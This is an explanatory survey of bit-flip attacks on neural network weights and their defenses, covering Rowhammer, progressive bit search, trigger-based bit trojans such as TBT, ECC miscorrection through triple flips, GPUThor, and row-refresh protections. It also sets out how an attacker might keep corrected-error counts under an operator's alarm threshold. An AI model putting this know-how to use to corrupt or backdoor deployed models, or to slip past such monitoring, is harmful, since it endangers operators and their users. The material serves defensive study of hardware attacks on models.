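# Protecting neural network weights against malicious bit flips

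## What does a malicious bit flip do to a neural network, and what can a defense do about it?

A neural network computes its answers using weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and stored in memory as bits while the network is in use. Somebody who can change those bits can change what the network computes without touching its inputs or training data. In a bit-flip attack, the attacker changes chosen 0s to 1s, or 1s to 0s, in a model's stored weights or in the code that runs it, to make the model fail in a way they want. Most research on these attacks dates from 2019 onward and began with image classifiers. Defenses range from special memory chips to changes in how a network is trained.

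### Where the weights sit, and how an attacker reaches them

Before a trained model can process any input, software loads its weights from disk into the machine's main memory if a CPU does the computing, or into the graphics card's own memory if a GPU does. Both are forms of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). The processor's caches hold small portions of the weights at a time, but the full set stays in DRAM for as long as the service runs. The weights don't change in normal operation, as Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Terminal Brain Damage*, so a flipped bit affects every later input until someone reloads the model. Constant weights also help a defender, because any change to them is an error.

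DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row at short intervals, typically 32 to 64 milliseconds. In a fault called Rowhammer, a program opens one row so often that cells in nearby rows lose charge more quickly, and a cell that loses too much before its next refresh changes its value. The attacker doesn't need permission to write to the victim's data, only a program on the same machine with access to a neighboring row. But only some cells are weak enough to flip, their positions differ from chip to chip, and each tends to flip in one particular direction. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) explains how these constraints limit an attack on a model. Memory is divided into pages of 4,096 bytes, and a given weight has a fixed place within its page. The attacker must therefore find a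 page with a weak cell at exactly that place, flipping in the right direction, and must get the victim's data to land on it. If the attacker wants to flip several bits in the same page, there may be no suitable location anywhere.

Researchers therefore consider a flip budget, the number of bits an attacker can flip in practice. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites DeepHammer's 24 flips as an example of such a maximum. That figure may be too low for some hardware. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) induced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on NVIDIA workstation GPUs with error correction off, though the attacker still cannot choose which cells are weak.

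### Two worked flips

How much harm one flip does depends first of all on the number format. Many deployed models use quantized weights. Each weight is a small integer, usually of 8 bits, which the hardware multiplies by a scale factor that all the weights of a layer share. The integers are in two's complement, the standard format for signed numbers, where the top bit counts as −128 and the others count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1:

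integer = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + 2·b₁ + b₀

weight = scale × integer

The integer 5 is 00000101. Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, a change of 128 steps. Flipping the lowest bit instead gives 4, a change of one step. The top bit is the most significant bit, and in this format it is also the sign bit.

This damage is limited. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) sets the scale to the layer's largest weight divided by 127, a common choice, so 128 steps are roughly the size of that largest weight. If the largest weight is 0.5, a flip from 5 to −123 changes the stored weight from about 0.02 to about −0.48. The new value is badly wrong for this weight, but other weights in the layer already have magnitudes that large.

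Floating-point formats have no such ceiling. The 16-bit format FP16 has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, and for ordinary values the number is

± m × 2^(e − 15)

where m, between 1 and 2, comes from the mantissa bits and e is the exponent field read as an integer. The weight 0.01 is about 1.28 × 2⁻⁷, so e is 8, or 01000 in binary. Flip the top exponent bit and e becomes 11000, which is 24. The weight is now 1.28 × 2⁹, about 655. One flip has multiplied it by 65,536. Trained weights are mostly well below 1 in size, and every such number has a 0 in that position, so the same flip is available nearly everywhere in the model. A flip in the lowest mantissa bit, by contrast, moves 0.01 by less than 0.00001.

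A weight of 655 dominates every sum it enters when its neighbors are only a few hundredths. Hong and colleagues flipped individual bits in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights and estimated that, for 40 to 50% of a model's parameters, a single flip could make the model lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the effect on a real GPU, where flipping the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight left five classifiers below 0.2% accuracy, while flips in the mantissa had almost no effect.

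### Finding the bits that matter

A random bit flip in a network with 8-bit weights rarely does visible harm. Yao and colleagues found that a single flip caused no observable accuracy loss 99% of the time. Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 93 million weight bits. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell by less than one percentage point. Random flips do little damage because most bits are low-order and most weights have little influence on any one answer. To break such a model with only a few flips, an attacker has to find its critical bits, the few whose flips do unusually large damage. Testing all 93 million one by one would be very slow.

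Rakin and colleagues proposed a shortcut called progressive bit search. The attacker runs a small batch of images (256 in their ImageNet experiments) through a private copy of the model and computes a loss, a number that grows as the copy's outputs depart from those of the intact network. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, then gives the gradient of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The formula above gives a bit's gradient as the weight's gradient times the scale times the bit's place value, so a sign bit scores 128 times as high as the lowest bit of the same weight. Some high-scoring bits are of no use to the attacker because they already have the harmful value, and flipping them would lower the loss.

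Gradients describe small changes, but flipping a sign bit is a large one, so the attacker uses the ranking only to choose which bits to test. In each layer, the attacker flips the highest-scoring bit in the copy, measures the loss and flips it back. The attacker then keeps whichever flip raised the loss most across all layers. The next round uses new gradients computed on the damaged copy, because a bit that mattered little in the intact network may matter much more after the first flip. According to *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023), if no single flip raises the loss, the search moves on to combinations of two or more.

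The 2019 result that drew attention to quantized models came from this search. Over five runs, a median of 13 flips out of 93 million bits cut the ImageNet accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.5% (69.8% for the floating-point original) to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 needed only 11 flips, though it has more than twice as many weight bits.

The location of the flipped bits also mattered, at least in one architecture. Rakin and colleagues confined the attack to a single layer of VGG16, an older classifier without the shortcut connections of a ResNet, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. Twenty flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, again the level of guessing, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at about 85%. They attribute the difference to later layers amplifying early errors. They add that in ResNets the chosen flips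 spread more evenly, so a defender cannot protect only the early layers.

These flips were simulated. Yao and colleagues later carried out the attack with Rowhammer on real machines, searching only among bits that the memory at hand could flip. Across 12 network architectures, between 2 and 24 flips reduced the model to guessing within minutes. This is better evidence that the threat is practical, since an unrestricted search may pick bits that no real attacker could reach. However, progressive bit search is greedy, taking the best single step each time and never reconsidering, so a cleverer search might need fewer than 13 flips.

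### Wrecking a model, or steering it

Progressive bit search, as described so far, is an untargeted attack, meant to destroy accuracy on all inputs. An operator will probably notice when a classifier's accuracy drops to the level of random guessing. A targeted attack changes the output only for chosen inputs, or for inputs that carry a trigger (a pattern the attacker adds), and leaves other outputs intact. Three targeted attacks recur in the literature on defenses.

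- Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, short for Targeted Bit Trojan, generated a trigger patch and flipped 84 of 88 million weight bits, all in the last layer of a ResNet-18, after which 92% of CIFAR-10 test images with the patch went to the class they had picked.
- Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *ProFlip*, let the search choose among all the layers and reached a success rate above 94% on the same kind of model with 12 flips.
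- Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, introduced TA-LBF, which needs no trigger and makes an 8-bit ResNet-18 misclassify one particular ImageNet picture with 7.37 flips on average.

TA-LBF lowered accuracy on other images by only 0.09%. An operator who ran a test set through the deployed model every hour would almost certainly miss that drop. A later version of the attack, described in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022), added a trigger and needed only 3.4 bit flips on average, with a success rate of 95.63%.

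Flip counts like these appear to depend heavily on an attack's settings, such as how many weights it may alter. When Chen, Fu and colleagues ran TBT for comparison, on the same architecture and dataset as the original paper, they counted 413 flips, about five times the number in that paper, for a success rate of 93.2%. Evidence that a defense multiplies the flips one attack needs is therefore perhaps weaker evidence that it will resist other attacks.

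### Prevent, detect, repair, tolerate

A defender can try to prevent the flip, detect it, repair the damage, or build a model that tolerates it.

Either the memory hardware or the system software can prevent bit flips. Memory can refresh a threatened row before its cells lose too much charge, and an operating system can keep other users' data out of the rows next to the model. Successful prevention protects everything in memory from both targeted and untargeted attacks, and it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. But whoever deploys a model often has no say over the hardware. Wang and colleagues object that many such measures work only on particular platforms, and that some small devices lack error-correcting memory.

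Detection exploits the fact that weights should never change during use. Before deployment the defender computes a golden signature, a short value derived from the intact weights, and stores it safely. While the model runs, a monitor computes the value again and compares. Three kinds of signature come up repeatedly:

- A checksum is a short value that simple arithmetic, such as adding up the weights in a block, produces from the data, and it catches most accidental changes.
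- A hash is a short value of fixed length that a function computes from data of any length, and for a cryptographic hash nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same value.
- A message authentication code (MAC) is a signature that the defender computes with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can forge it.

Detection has a great advantage over methods built to hinder a particular search, because it does not depend on how the attacker picked the bits. But the monitor takes time to run, an attacker may do harm between two checks, and the monitor's own code sits in memory, where its bits can also be flipped. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *BITSHIELD* that in models compiled into standalone programs, a single flip in the code can skip the comparison without changing the weights or the signature.

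Repair replaces a corrupted value with the correct one, or at least a harmless one. Error-correcting memory corrects a single wrong bit in a block as it reads the block. Software that finds a damaged group of weights can reload a clean copy from disk, or set the group to zero and accept a small loss of accuracy. Without repair, an operator who detects corruption must either stop the service or run a model known to be corrupt, and stopping the service may be enough for an attacker who only wanted to cause disruption.

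Tolerance means that the model still works after a flip, even an unnoticed one. The 8-bit format already provides some tolerance, as the two worked flips show. Defenders can narrow the range of the weights further, train the network with flips in mind, or vary the path of the computation so that flips planned for one path fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone with enough flips can defeat any model of this kind, so they aim to make attacks harder. A fair evaluation therefore compares how many more flips the attacker needs with the extra computing time and any loss of clean accuracy, which is the protected model's accuracy when nobody attacks it.

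### What the attacker knows

Nearly all of this work assumes an attacker who knows the network's architecture and weights, and often where the weights are stored in memory. The attacker usually has a small sample of ordinary inputs, but no access to the training data or the training process. Yao and colleagues justify assuming this much knowledge on the grounds that many services run publicly available pretrained models, and that attackers can sometimes recover private weights through side channels such as power consumption or electromagnetic emissions.

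Assuming that the attacker knows the weights surely overstates the threat to some private models. How much that knowledge helps depends on the number format. Hong and colleagues found that an attacker who knew nothing about a floating-point model and couldn't control where the flips landed could still do serious damage, because so many bit positions are harmful. With 8-bit weights, 100 random flips do almost nothing, so a blind attacker has little chance of success, and keeping the weights secret would help if they stayed secret.

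A defense also has to face an adaptive attacker, who knows everything about it except its secret keys and random numbers, and plans around it. This attacker is assumed to know, for example, which layers are protected and how the software groups weights for a checksum. Wang and colleagues make this assumption for their own method, where the attacker knows the mechanism and parameters and lacks only the random numbers drawn while the model runs.

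## How far does error-correcting memory protect model weights?

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits alongside the data and uses them at every read to test whether the data has changed. The common kind, SECDED ECC (single-error correction, double-error detection), repairs one wrong bit in each protected block of memory and detects two. It requires no change to the model and does not reduce clean accuracy. In 2025 NVIDIA recommended it as a defense against Rowhammer on graphics cards, and it was enough to stop every GPU attack published before August 2026. GPUThor, published that month, can defeat it, but the attack usually causes a crash and only rarely changes a value undetected.

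### One, two and three flips in a small code

An error-correcting code leaves most bit patterns unused, and the ones it uses are called codewords. In a SECDED code, any two codewords differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the stored pattern differs from the original codeword in one bit and from any other in at least three, so restoring the nearest codeword is safe. After two flips, several codewords may be equally near, and after three, the nearest may be the wrong one.

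The (8,4) code is small enough to work by hand. It stores four data bits in eight, and only 16 of the 256 possible patterns are codewords. Suppose a quantized weight is the integer 53, or 00110101, and the code protects its upper half, 0011. The eight stored bits are then:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | check | check | data (sign bit) | check | data | data | data | check |
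| Bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each check bit makes the number of 1s in some group of positions even. The first covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, the third (at position 4) covers 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the last covers all eight. When the memory reads the word, the decoder recounts every group and adds 1 if the first has become odd, 2 if the second has and 4 if the third has. If only one bit has flipped, the sum is its position, with zero meaning position 8. The group of all eight shows whether the number of flips was odd or even.

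If the sign bit at position 3 flips, the first and second groups become odd and the third stays even, so the sum is 1 + 2 = 3. The group of all eight also becomes odd, as expected after one flip. The decoder flips position 3 back, which restores the weight to 53.

If positions 3 and 5 both flip, the first group stays even because it contains both, while the second and third become odd, and the sum is 6. But the group of all eight is even, which rules out a single flip, so the decoder reports an error that it cannot correct. It cannot choose a repair because four different codewords are exactly two flips from the word it read.

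Finally, suppose an attacker flips positions 1, 2 and 8. All three are check bits, so the data are still intact. The first and second groups become odd, the sum is 3, and the group of all eight is odd. A single flip at position 3 would produce the same signs, so the decoder "repairs" the sign bit. This miscorrection changes 0011 to 1011 and the weight from 53 to −75, with no alarm. In the (8,4) code, every set of three flips causes a miscorrection, because an odd number of flips always looks like a single flip. Four well-chosen flips are even better for an attacker, because they turn one codeword into another and every check passes.

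### Longer words, and codes that vendors do not publish

Using four check bits for every four data bits would halve the capacity of the memory. Longer codes have less overhead because each additional check bit doubles the number of positions the decoder can identify. The classic layout for server memory protects 64 data bits with eight check bits, an overhead of one eighth. One check bit covers the whole word, and the other seven form a number that can identify 2⁷ = 128 positions. The word has only 72 positions, so 56 of the numbers are unused, and the decoder detects an error when three flips produce one of them. A longer code may therefore catch some triple flips that the (8,4) code would miscorrect, but a longer word also has more cells in which a second or third flip can occur.

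NVIDIA does not disclose the error-correcting code on its workstation cards. In their GPUThor work, Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto inferred its basic structure from how a card behaved under attack. Earlier work suggested that the card keeps two bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data. The group sometimes saw the card correct two flips in one 32-byte unit at the same time, which a single SECDED code could not do. They concluded that each 16-byte half has its own code with one byte of check bits.

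That conclusion must be incomplete. Sixteen bytes of data and one byte of check bits make 136 positions, but a SECDED code with eight check bits can cover at most 128. Covering 128 data bits requires nine check bits. Either the real layout differs, or a few double flips would be mistaken for single flips and silently miscorrected. Lin and colleagues describe no such case, but they examined fewer than a hundred uncorrectable errors. The uncertainty matters to defenders because nobody outside NVIDIA can calculate how often this memory miscorrects.

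### From servers to graphics cards

Rowhammer researchers got past ECC on servers first. *Exploiting Correcting Codes* (Cojocar, Razavi, Giuffrida and Bos, 2019) demonstrated an attack on DDR3 memory. ECC repairs single flips before a program can see them, which makes it hard for an attacker to find two or three weak cells in one word. But on those machines a read took measurably longer when the memory had to make a repair, and that delay revealed the weak cells. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the first successful attack on the newer DDR4 servers.

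In the same year, GPUHammer brought these attacks to graphics cards, leaving five classifiers below 0.2% accuracy. Lin and colleagues hammered four banks (independent sections of a memory chip) on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and found only eight flips. They tried four of the flips on models, and two of those hit a top exponent bit. They allowed 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, and each attempt placed the flip on a different weight. The better-studied of the two flips took an average of eight attempts to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

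SECDED would have repaired all eight flips, as Lin and colleagues concluded, because no two shared a row and so no two could share a protected word. They left attacks on cards with ECC enabled to later work. In a July 2025 notice, NVIDIA said the researchers had shown that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). That was accurate for the flips anyone had produced by then. NVIDIA advised owners of its workstation and data center cards, from Volta to Blackwell, to make sure ECC was on (TechSpot, *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*).

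Owners had to be told because ECC on these cards is usually off. The A6000 has no separate chips for check bits and keeps them in ordinary memory, so ECC reduces capacity and adds traffic. Lin and colleagues put the memory overhead at 6.5% (GPUThor's two bytes in 32 would make it 6.25%) and measured a loss of up to 12% in memory bandwidth. Machine-learning programs ran 3% to 10% slower. They call these overheads reasonable, and they probably are for a service that shares a card among strangers, but someone working alone on a private machine may decide otherwise. *GPUBreach* (2026), a later attack that used GPU flips to take over the host computer, assumed that ECC was off for this reason, noting that users in such settings had seen no evidence of a threat. Some users cannot turn ECC on. Three of the four cards in the GPUThor experiments were rented, and the cloud provider offered no way to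 enable it.

### GPUThor

SECDED is enough when flips are scarce. GPUThor caused 500 times as many flips per gigabyte as the best earlier GPU attack, and when flips are that dense, some land in the same word. Lin and colleagues first counted how often this happened with ECC switched off, in four banks on each of four NVIDIA Ampere cards.

| Card | Flips per bank | 16-byte blocks with two flips | 16-byte blocks with three flips |
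|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 4,548 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 4,689 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 53 | 0 |

In total, there were 387 double flips and two triple flips among roughly 189,000 flips. More than 99% of the flips were alone in their block, where SECDED would have corrected them. The A5000 had about five times as many flips per bank as the A4000 but more than 20 times as many double flips, as expected if flips occur more or less independently and the number of pairs grows with the square of flip density. A memory only slightly more prone to flips than these could therefore have many more flips that ECC can't correct.

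Some press accounts presented the 387 and the two as errors that got through working ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) did so, and also said the host takeover with ECC on worked on all four cards. Lin and colleagues could enable ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. Hammering four of its banks for about a day each caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption, or roughly one crash an hour. Another circulating figure, one crash every two hours, comes from a single bank that produced 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption in a day, as The Hacker News reported in August. Lin and colleagues estimate a crash every 20 minutes for the A5000, but nobody has measured it.

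The silent corruption was a triple flip, much like the one in the (8,4) example. The card logged it as a corrected error, flipped a fourth bit at a position that depended only on the other three, and kept running. Unlike textbook SECDED, the card also attempted a repair when it detected a double flip, leaving between two and 13 wrong bits, about five on average. The running program could keep reading the damaged data for around ten milliseconds before the driver stopped it.

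An uncorrectable error stops everything on the card, for all users, until somebody resets it. Lin and colleagues cite a typical recovery time of about 20 minutes for a cloud machine, and calculate that a patient attacker could keep an A6000 out of service for 5.5 hours a day. The card has some protection, since it retires the affected row after each such error and uses a spare, but a bank has only eight spares. The ninth error came within 18 hours, and the A6000 then marked itself as defective and eligible for replacement.

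The same attack produced no flips on a laptop RTX 3080, the A10, several workstation and server cards of the later Ada generation, the RTX 4090 (GDDR6X memory), or the A30 (stacked HBM2 memory). GPUHammer had found none on an A100 with HBM2e. NVIDIA also points out that the tested GDDR6X and HBM2e devices showed no flips, according to CyberInsider (2026). These results are encouraging, but failing to find flips is weaker evidence than finding them. Lin and colleagues tested one gigabyte per card with patterns tuned for Ampere GDDR6, and they suggest that other memories may just need different patterns. HBM2e also corrects single flips inside the chip, which can hide them from testers.

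NVIDIA published new guidance, Security Notice 5873, in August 2026 (The Next Web dates it to the 21st). According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing capacity for researchers, NVIDIA still recommends turning ECC on but no longer treats it as complete protection. It also recommends isolating the card from the host's memory, reviewing who shares each card, and monitoring ECC errors. No driver update fully fixes the problem, since the weakness is in the hardware. The attack code was not yet public in early October 2026, and The Next Web gives 15 November as the planned release date.

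### What gets through to the weights

Error-correcting memory (ECC) corrects a single flipped bit in a protected block, so the flip doesn't affect what the model computes. Two flips in the same block stop the service. An attacker who wants the model to keep running with a wrong weight must therefore flip at least three bits in one block.

Even without ECC, an attacker needs a weak cell at exactly the right place in a page. With SECDED, the attacker needs three weak cells within the same 16 bytes, and their flips, together with the one the decoder adds, must do the intended damage. The A5000 had two such blocks among about 94,000 flips, and the A6000 produced one silent corruption in about four days of hammering. At that rate, TA-LBF, which needs about seven chosen flips, and progressive bit search, which needs 13, both look infeasible on the cards tested. Lin and colleagues did not try to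 corrupt weights with ECC on.

An attacker who is satisfied with random damage has better odds, at least if the weights are in FP16. A 16-byte block holds eight FP16 weights, each with one top exponent bit. If a silent corruption changes four random positions among the block's 136, the chance that it hits at least one of those eight bits is a little over one in five. One hit would probably ruin the model. A block of 8-bit weights has 16 sign bits, so the chance of hitting at least one is nearly two in five, but a single random sign flip rarely does visible harm. ECC and an 8-bit format therefore complement each other, since the errors that ECC misses are few and untargeted, and quantized models tolerate such errors well.

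The bigger danger to weights on an ECC-protected card comes from bit flips elsewhere in memory. GPUThor's most serious demonstrations corrupted page tables, the records a GPU uses to translate a program's addresses into places in memory. A program that controls these tables can read and write other programs' memory. On the A6000 with ECC on, Lin and colleagues used the silent corruption to gain this access and then take control of the host computer. They also did so within the ten-millisecond window after a detected error, but only on hosts without the isolation NVIDIA recommends (the IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device can reach). An intruder with that access can overwrite the weights without triggering an ECC error, because the memory computes new check bits for each ordinary write. The preparation took about four days. Both routes need a multi-bit error at a suitable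 position, which was the case for the one silent corruption and 26 of the 94 detected errors.

A program crash may be all that an attacker who wants disruption needs. It is still better for the operator than a ruined model, because the operator knows at once that something is wrong and serves wrong answers for a few milliseconds at most. For a model that steers a vehicle, it is less clear that crashing the program is better. Server cards from the A100 onward can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, so that other users' programs keep running. Lin and colleagues note that these cards still rely on SECDED-level codes, so a triple flip would remain a problem if anyone produced one on them.

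Stronger codes would help. Chipkill, a server scheme that survives the failure of an entire memory chip, tolerates far more flips than SECDED. Lin and colleagues recommend codes of that strength for GPUs, along with better refresh-based protection in the memory itself. They warn that the extra check bits would reduce capacity and bandwidth on cards that SECDED already slows by up to 10%.

### Error counts as an alarm

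Even corrected errors can warn an operator of an attack. The A6000 counts them, and the command-line tool nvidia-smi displays the total. Rowhammer against ECC causes many corrections because single flips vastly outnumber multiple ones. If the A6000's cells flip with ECC on as they did with it off, the card corrects about 600 flips for every uncorrectable error, and more than 50,000 for the one silent corruption seen. An operator who investigates the first few hundred corrections should have plenty of time to move the model elsewhere and reload its weights from a clean copy.

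The error counter is an imperfect alarm. Lin and colleagues found that it becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising, so an operator who starts watching late may see a steady number in the middle of an attack. The card retires rows only after uncorrectable errors that it detects, so silent errors never trigger this second warning sign. The card also doesn't log where a corrected flip occurred, so an operator can't tell from the count whether a flip was near the model. Any user of the card can read the counter, so an attacker can use a rising count to confirm that the hammering works.

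An adaptive attacker would try to stay under the operator's threshold for corrected errors. In their four-day search for usable cells, Lin and colleagues avoided uncorrectable errors by raising the intensity gradually and looking for the weak bits of a word one at a time. Each of those bits still flipped and needed correcting, so the search should have raised the count of corrected errors, but a tenant who rents the same card several times might spread the corrections across rentals. Lin and colleagues leave the study of such monitoring to future work. Operators will need to use their own machines' records to work out how many corrections a healthy card makes in a month and how many should cause concern.

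### Check bits inside the weights

Many small devices have no ECC memory. Guan, Ning and colleagues (2019) stored the check bits for 8-bit networks inside the weights themselves (*In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN*).

Guan and colleagues store the check bits of an error-correcting code inside the weights, so the protected model takes up no more memory than the original. In 8-bit two's complement, the top two bits of any integer from −64 to 63 are the same. For example, 5 is 00000101 and −5 is 11111011, whereas 100 is 01100100. If a weight is known to lie in that range, its second bit is spare, because it can be restored by copying the sign bit. Most trained weights are already small enough, and an added training step makes this dependable by pushing seven of every eight consecutive weights into the range and leaving the eighth free. Each group of eight weights therefore has seven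 spare bits out of 64. A SECDED code for a 64-bit word, including the check bits, needs exactly seven check bits, one to cover the whole word and six to identify one of 2⁶ = 64 positions.

The overhead shifts to training and decoding. Each time a group of eight weights is read from DRAM, the decoder must check and correct it, then restore each weight's second bit. Existing ECC circuits can do this with a small change. On a device without such circuits, software must do it, which slows every layer and adds code whose bits an attacker can flip.

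Guan and colleagues designed the scheme for random memory faults and tested it by injecting them. Against a deliberate attacker, it has the same weakness as SECDED, but slightly worse. All 64 position numbers belong to real bits, as in the (8,4) code, so any three flips in a group cause a wrong repair without being detected. An attacker who knows the scheme therefore has to place three flips in the same eight bytes. That is hard with Rowhammer, because even the A5000 had only two 8-byte blocks with three flips in the four banks tested. Placing them would be much easier for someone with physical access who can aim faults at chosen cells.

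## What else can memory hardware and system software do before a flip reaches the model?

ECC repairs data that has already changed. Other measures try to prevent the flip, or check the data against a cryptographic signature whenever the processor reads it. Target Row Refresh, a preventive measure, has been in ordinary memory for about a decade, and attackers have bypassed it many times. A much stronger measure is an optional part of the DDR5 standard. Operators can also control who shares a machine, without new hardware.

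### Refreshing rows before they flip

Refreshing a row restores the charge in its cells, so the attacker has to start again. A memory system that could spot every hammered row could prevent flips by refreshing that row's neighbors in time, but tracking the rows is hard. Taneja and Qureshi (2026) estimate in *From Fleet to Lab* that an attacker can open rows in one bank of DDR5 memory 620,000 times in the 32 milliseconds between refreshes of the same row. Recent DDR5 chips flip a bit after 5,000 to 12,000 openings of each neighboring row.

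Suppose the limit is a cautious 3,000 openings. A tracker that clears its counts every 32 milliseconds must act at 1,500, because an attacker could open a row almost 1,500 times before the reset and as many times after it. At most 620,000 / 1,500, or about 413, rows can reach that count in one period, so a tracker with slightly more entries than that can't miss any. Taneja and Qureshi list 416 entries per bank. They say the main reason nobody has adopted such a tracker commercially is that the hardware would have to search every entry each time a row opens.

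Target Row Refresh (TRR) uses far fewer entries. Hu, Brown and colleagues explain in *GDDRHammer* that the memory chip itself either counts openings for about 16 rows per bank or samples recent accesses at intervals. When a row passes a limit, the chip refreshes its neighbors alongside one of the regular refreshes. An attacker can overwhelm the tracker by hammering many rows at once. Most of these are dummies that fill the tracker, so the rows next to the victim go untracked. *TRRespass* (2020) introduced this method, which brought flips back on roughly 30% of the DDR4 modules tested.

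Manufacturers don't document how their TRR works. TRRespass dates the wide use of TRR inside DDR4 chips to about 2016, and reports a version in the memory controller (the circuit that sends commands to the memory) only on some Intel server processors. The GDDR6 memory on graphics cards has a similar defense. Hu and colleagues got past it by synchronizing their accesses with the refreshes and hammering from both sides of the victim row. They produced an average of 129 flips per bank, compared with two for GPUHammer, and nearly all the RTX A6000 cards they tested were vulnerable.

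### Counting more, and counting every row

Refresh Management (RFM) gives the chip more time to refresh threatened rows. The controller counts the total number of row openings in each bank. When the total reaches a limit, the controller can't open any more rows in that bank until it sends a regular refresh or an RFM command. The chip uses the pause to refresh the rows its own tracker has flagged, so RFM still depends on the tracker flagging the right ones. The DDR5, HBM3 and GDDR6 standards all include RFM, but Hu and colleagues cite two studies that found the controllers of DDR5 processors don't send the command.

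Per-Row Activation Counting (PRAC) gives every row its own counter, so the chip doesn't have to estimate how often each row is opened. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, added it to DDR5 in April 2024. Each row has a few extra cells that hold the count, and the chip reads, increments and rewrites them whenever it closes the row. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), when a count reaches the threshold, the chip raises an alert, and the controller may carry on for up to 180 nanoseconds before it must send one, two or four RFM commands. Each command halts the whole memory channel for 350 nanoseconds while the chip refreshes the neighboring rows. The paper also says that careful implementations of PRAC remain secure even if fewer than 100 openings can flip a bit, which is far fewer than current chips require.

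Updating the counters takes time even when no one is attacking. *PRACtical* (2025) reports that closing a row takes 36 nanoseconds instead of 15, and that ordinary programs slow down by 6% on average and up to 20%. Taneja and Qureshi measured an average slowdown of 8.4% in simulations. The slowdown mainly affects programs that jump between rows. A model that reads its weights in long sequential runs would probably slow down less, though neither group measured one.

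PRAC is still rare. Taneja and Qureshi noted in August 2026 that it remained optional in DDR5, and Google, which helped design PRAC, wrote in *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* that DDR5 systems did not yet support it. The coming LPDDR6 standard for mobile devices includes PRAC from the start, according to *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* on the technology site 3DTested. Existing modules will also stay in use for a long time, since cloud companies have begun to reuse memory from retired servers.

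Microsoft has put a defense called Sigries in the memory controller of its own server processor, the Azure Cobalt 200, where it can protect existing DDR5 modules. The controller has no record of which rows are physically next to each other, so it uses a DDR5 command called Directed Refresh Management (DRFM), which identifies a hammered row and has the memory chip refresh its neighbors. (The DDR5 specification doesn't allow a system to enable PRAC and DRFM together, according to Intel's *Rowhammer*.) Sigries gives each part of a bank its own tracker with a few dozen entries. Ordinary programs never fill the tracker, so they lose no speed. If an access pattern overflows it, the controller switches to sampling, and each opening of a row then has a small fixed chance of triggering a refresh of its neighbors. If that chance is 1 in 150, the probability that a row is opened 3,000 times without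 triggering a refresh is (149/150)³⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion.

Taneja and Qureshi argue that the switch back from sampling to tracking is unsafe because a row can carry over hundreds of openings from the sampling period, while the tracker restarts its count at zero. They calculate that an attacker who rotates among the parts of a bank could expect some row to pass its limit within about a second, compared with 13 years for sampling alone. Microsoft hasn't published the settings of the deployed version, so Taneja and Qureshi inferred them, and the true figure could be very different. Their proposed fix, FiRM, samples more often around each switch, but it exists only in simulation.

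### Moving the rows that hold critical weights

The measures so far treat all memory alike. In *DNN-Defender*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) protect only the rows that hold a network's critical bits. They assume that the attacker knows where these rows are and can follow them when they move. Their defense therefore moves the rows on a fixed schedule, before an attacker could complete enough row openings to flip a bit. Each move also refreshes the row, because copying a row inside DRAM means opening it.

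One swap takes four steps:

1. The controller picks a random row in the same section of the bank and copies it into a reserved row.
2. It copies the critical row over the random row's old location. The critical row now has new neighbors, and the attacker has to start counting again.
3. It copies the random row from the reserved row into the place that the critical row has left.
4. It copies a less important row near the critical one into the reserved row, which refreshes that row too. This row then serves as the random row for the next swap, so the last step of one swap doubles as the first step of the next.

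All the copying happens inside the memory chip, without using the channel to the processor. A copy takes about 90 nanoseconds, and a swap about 270.

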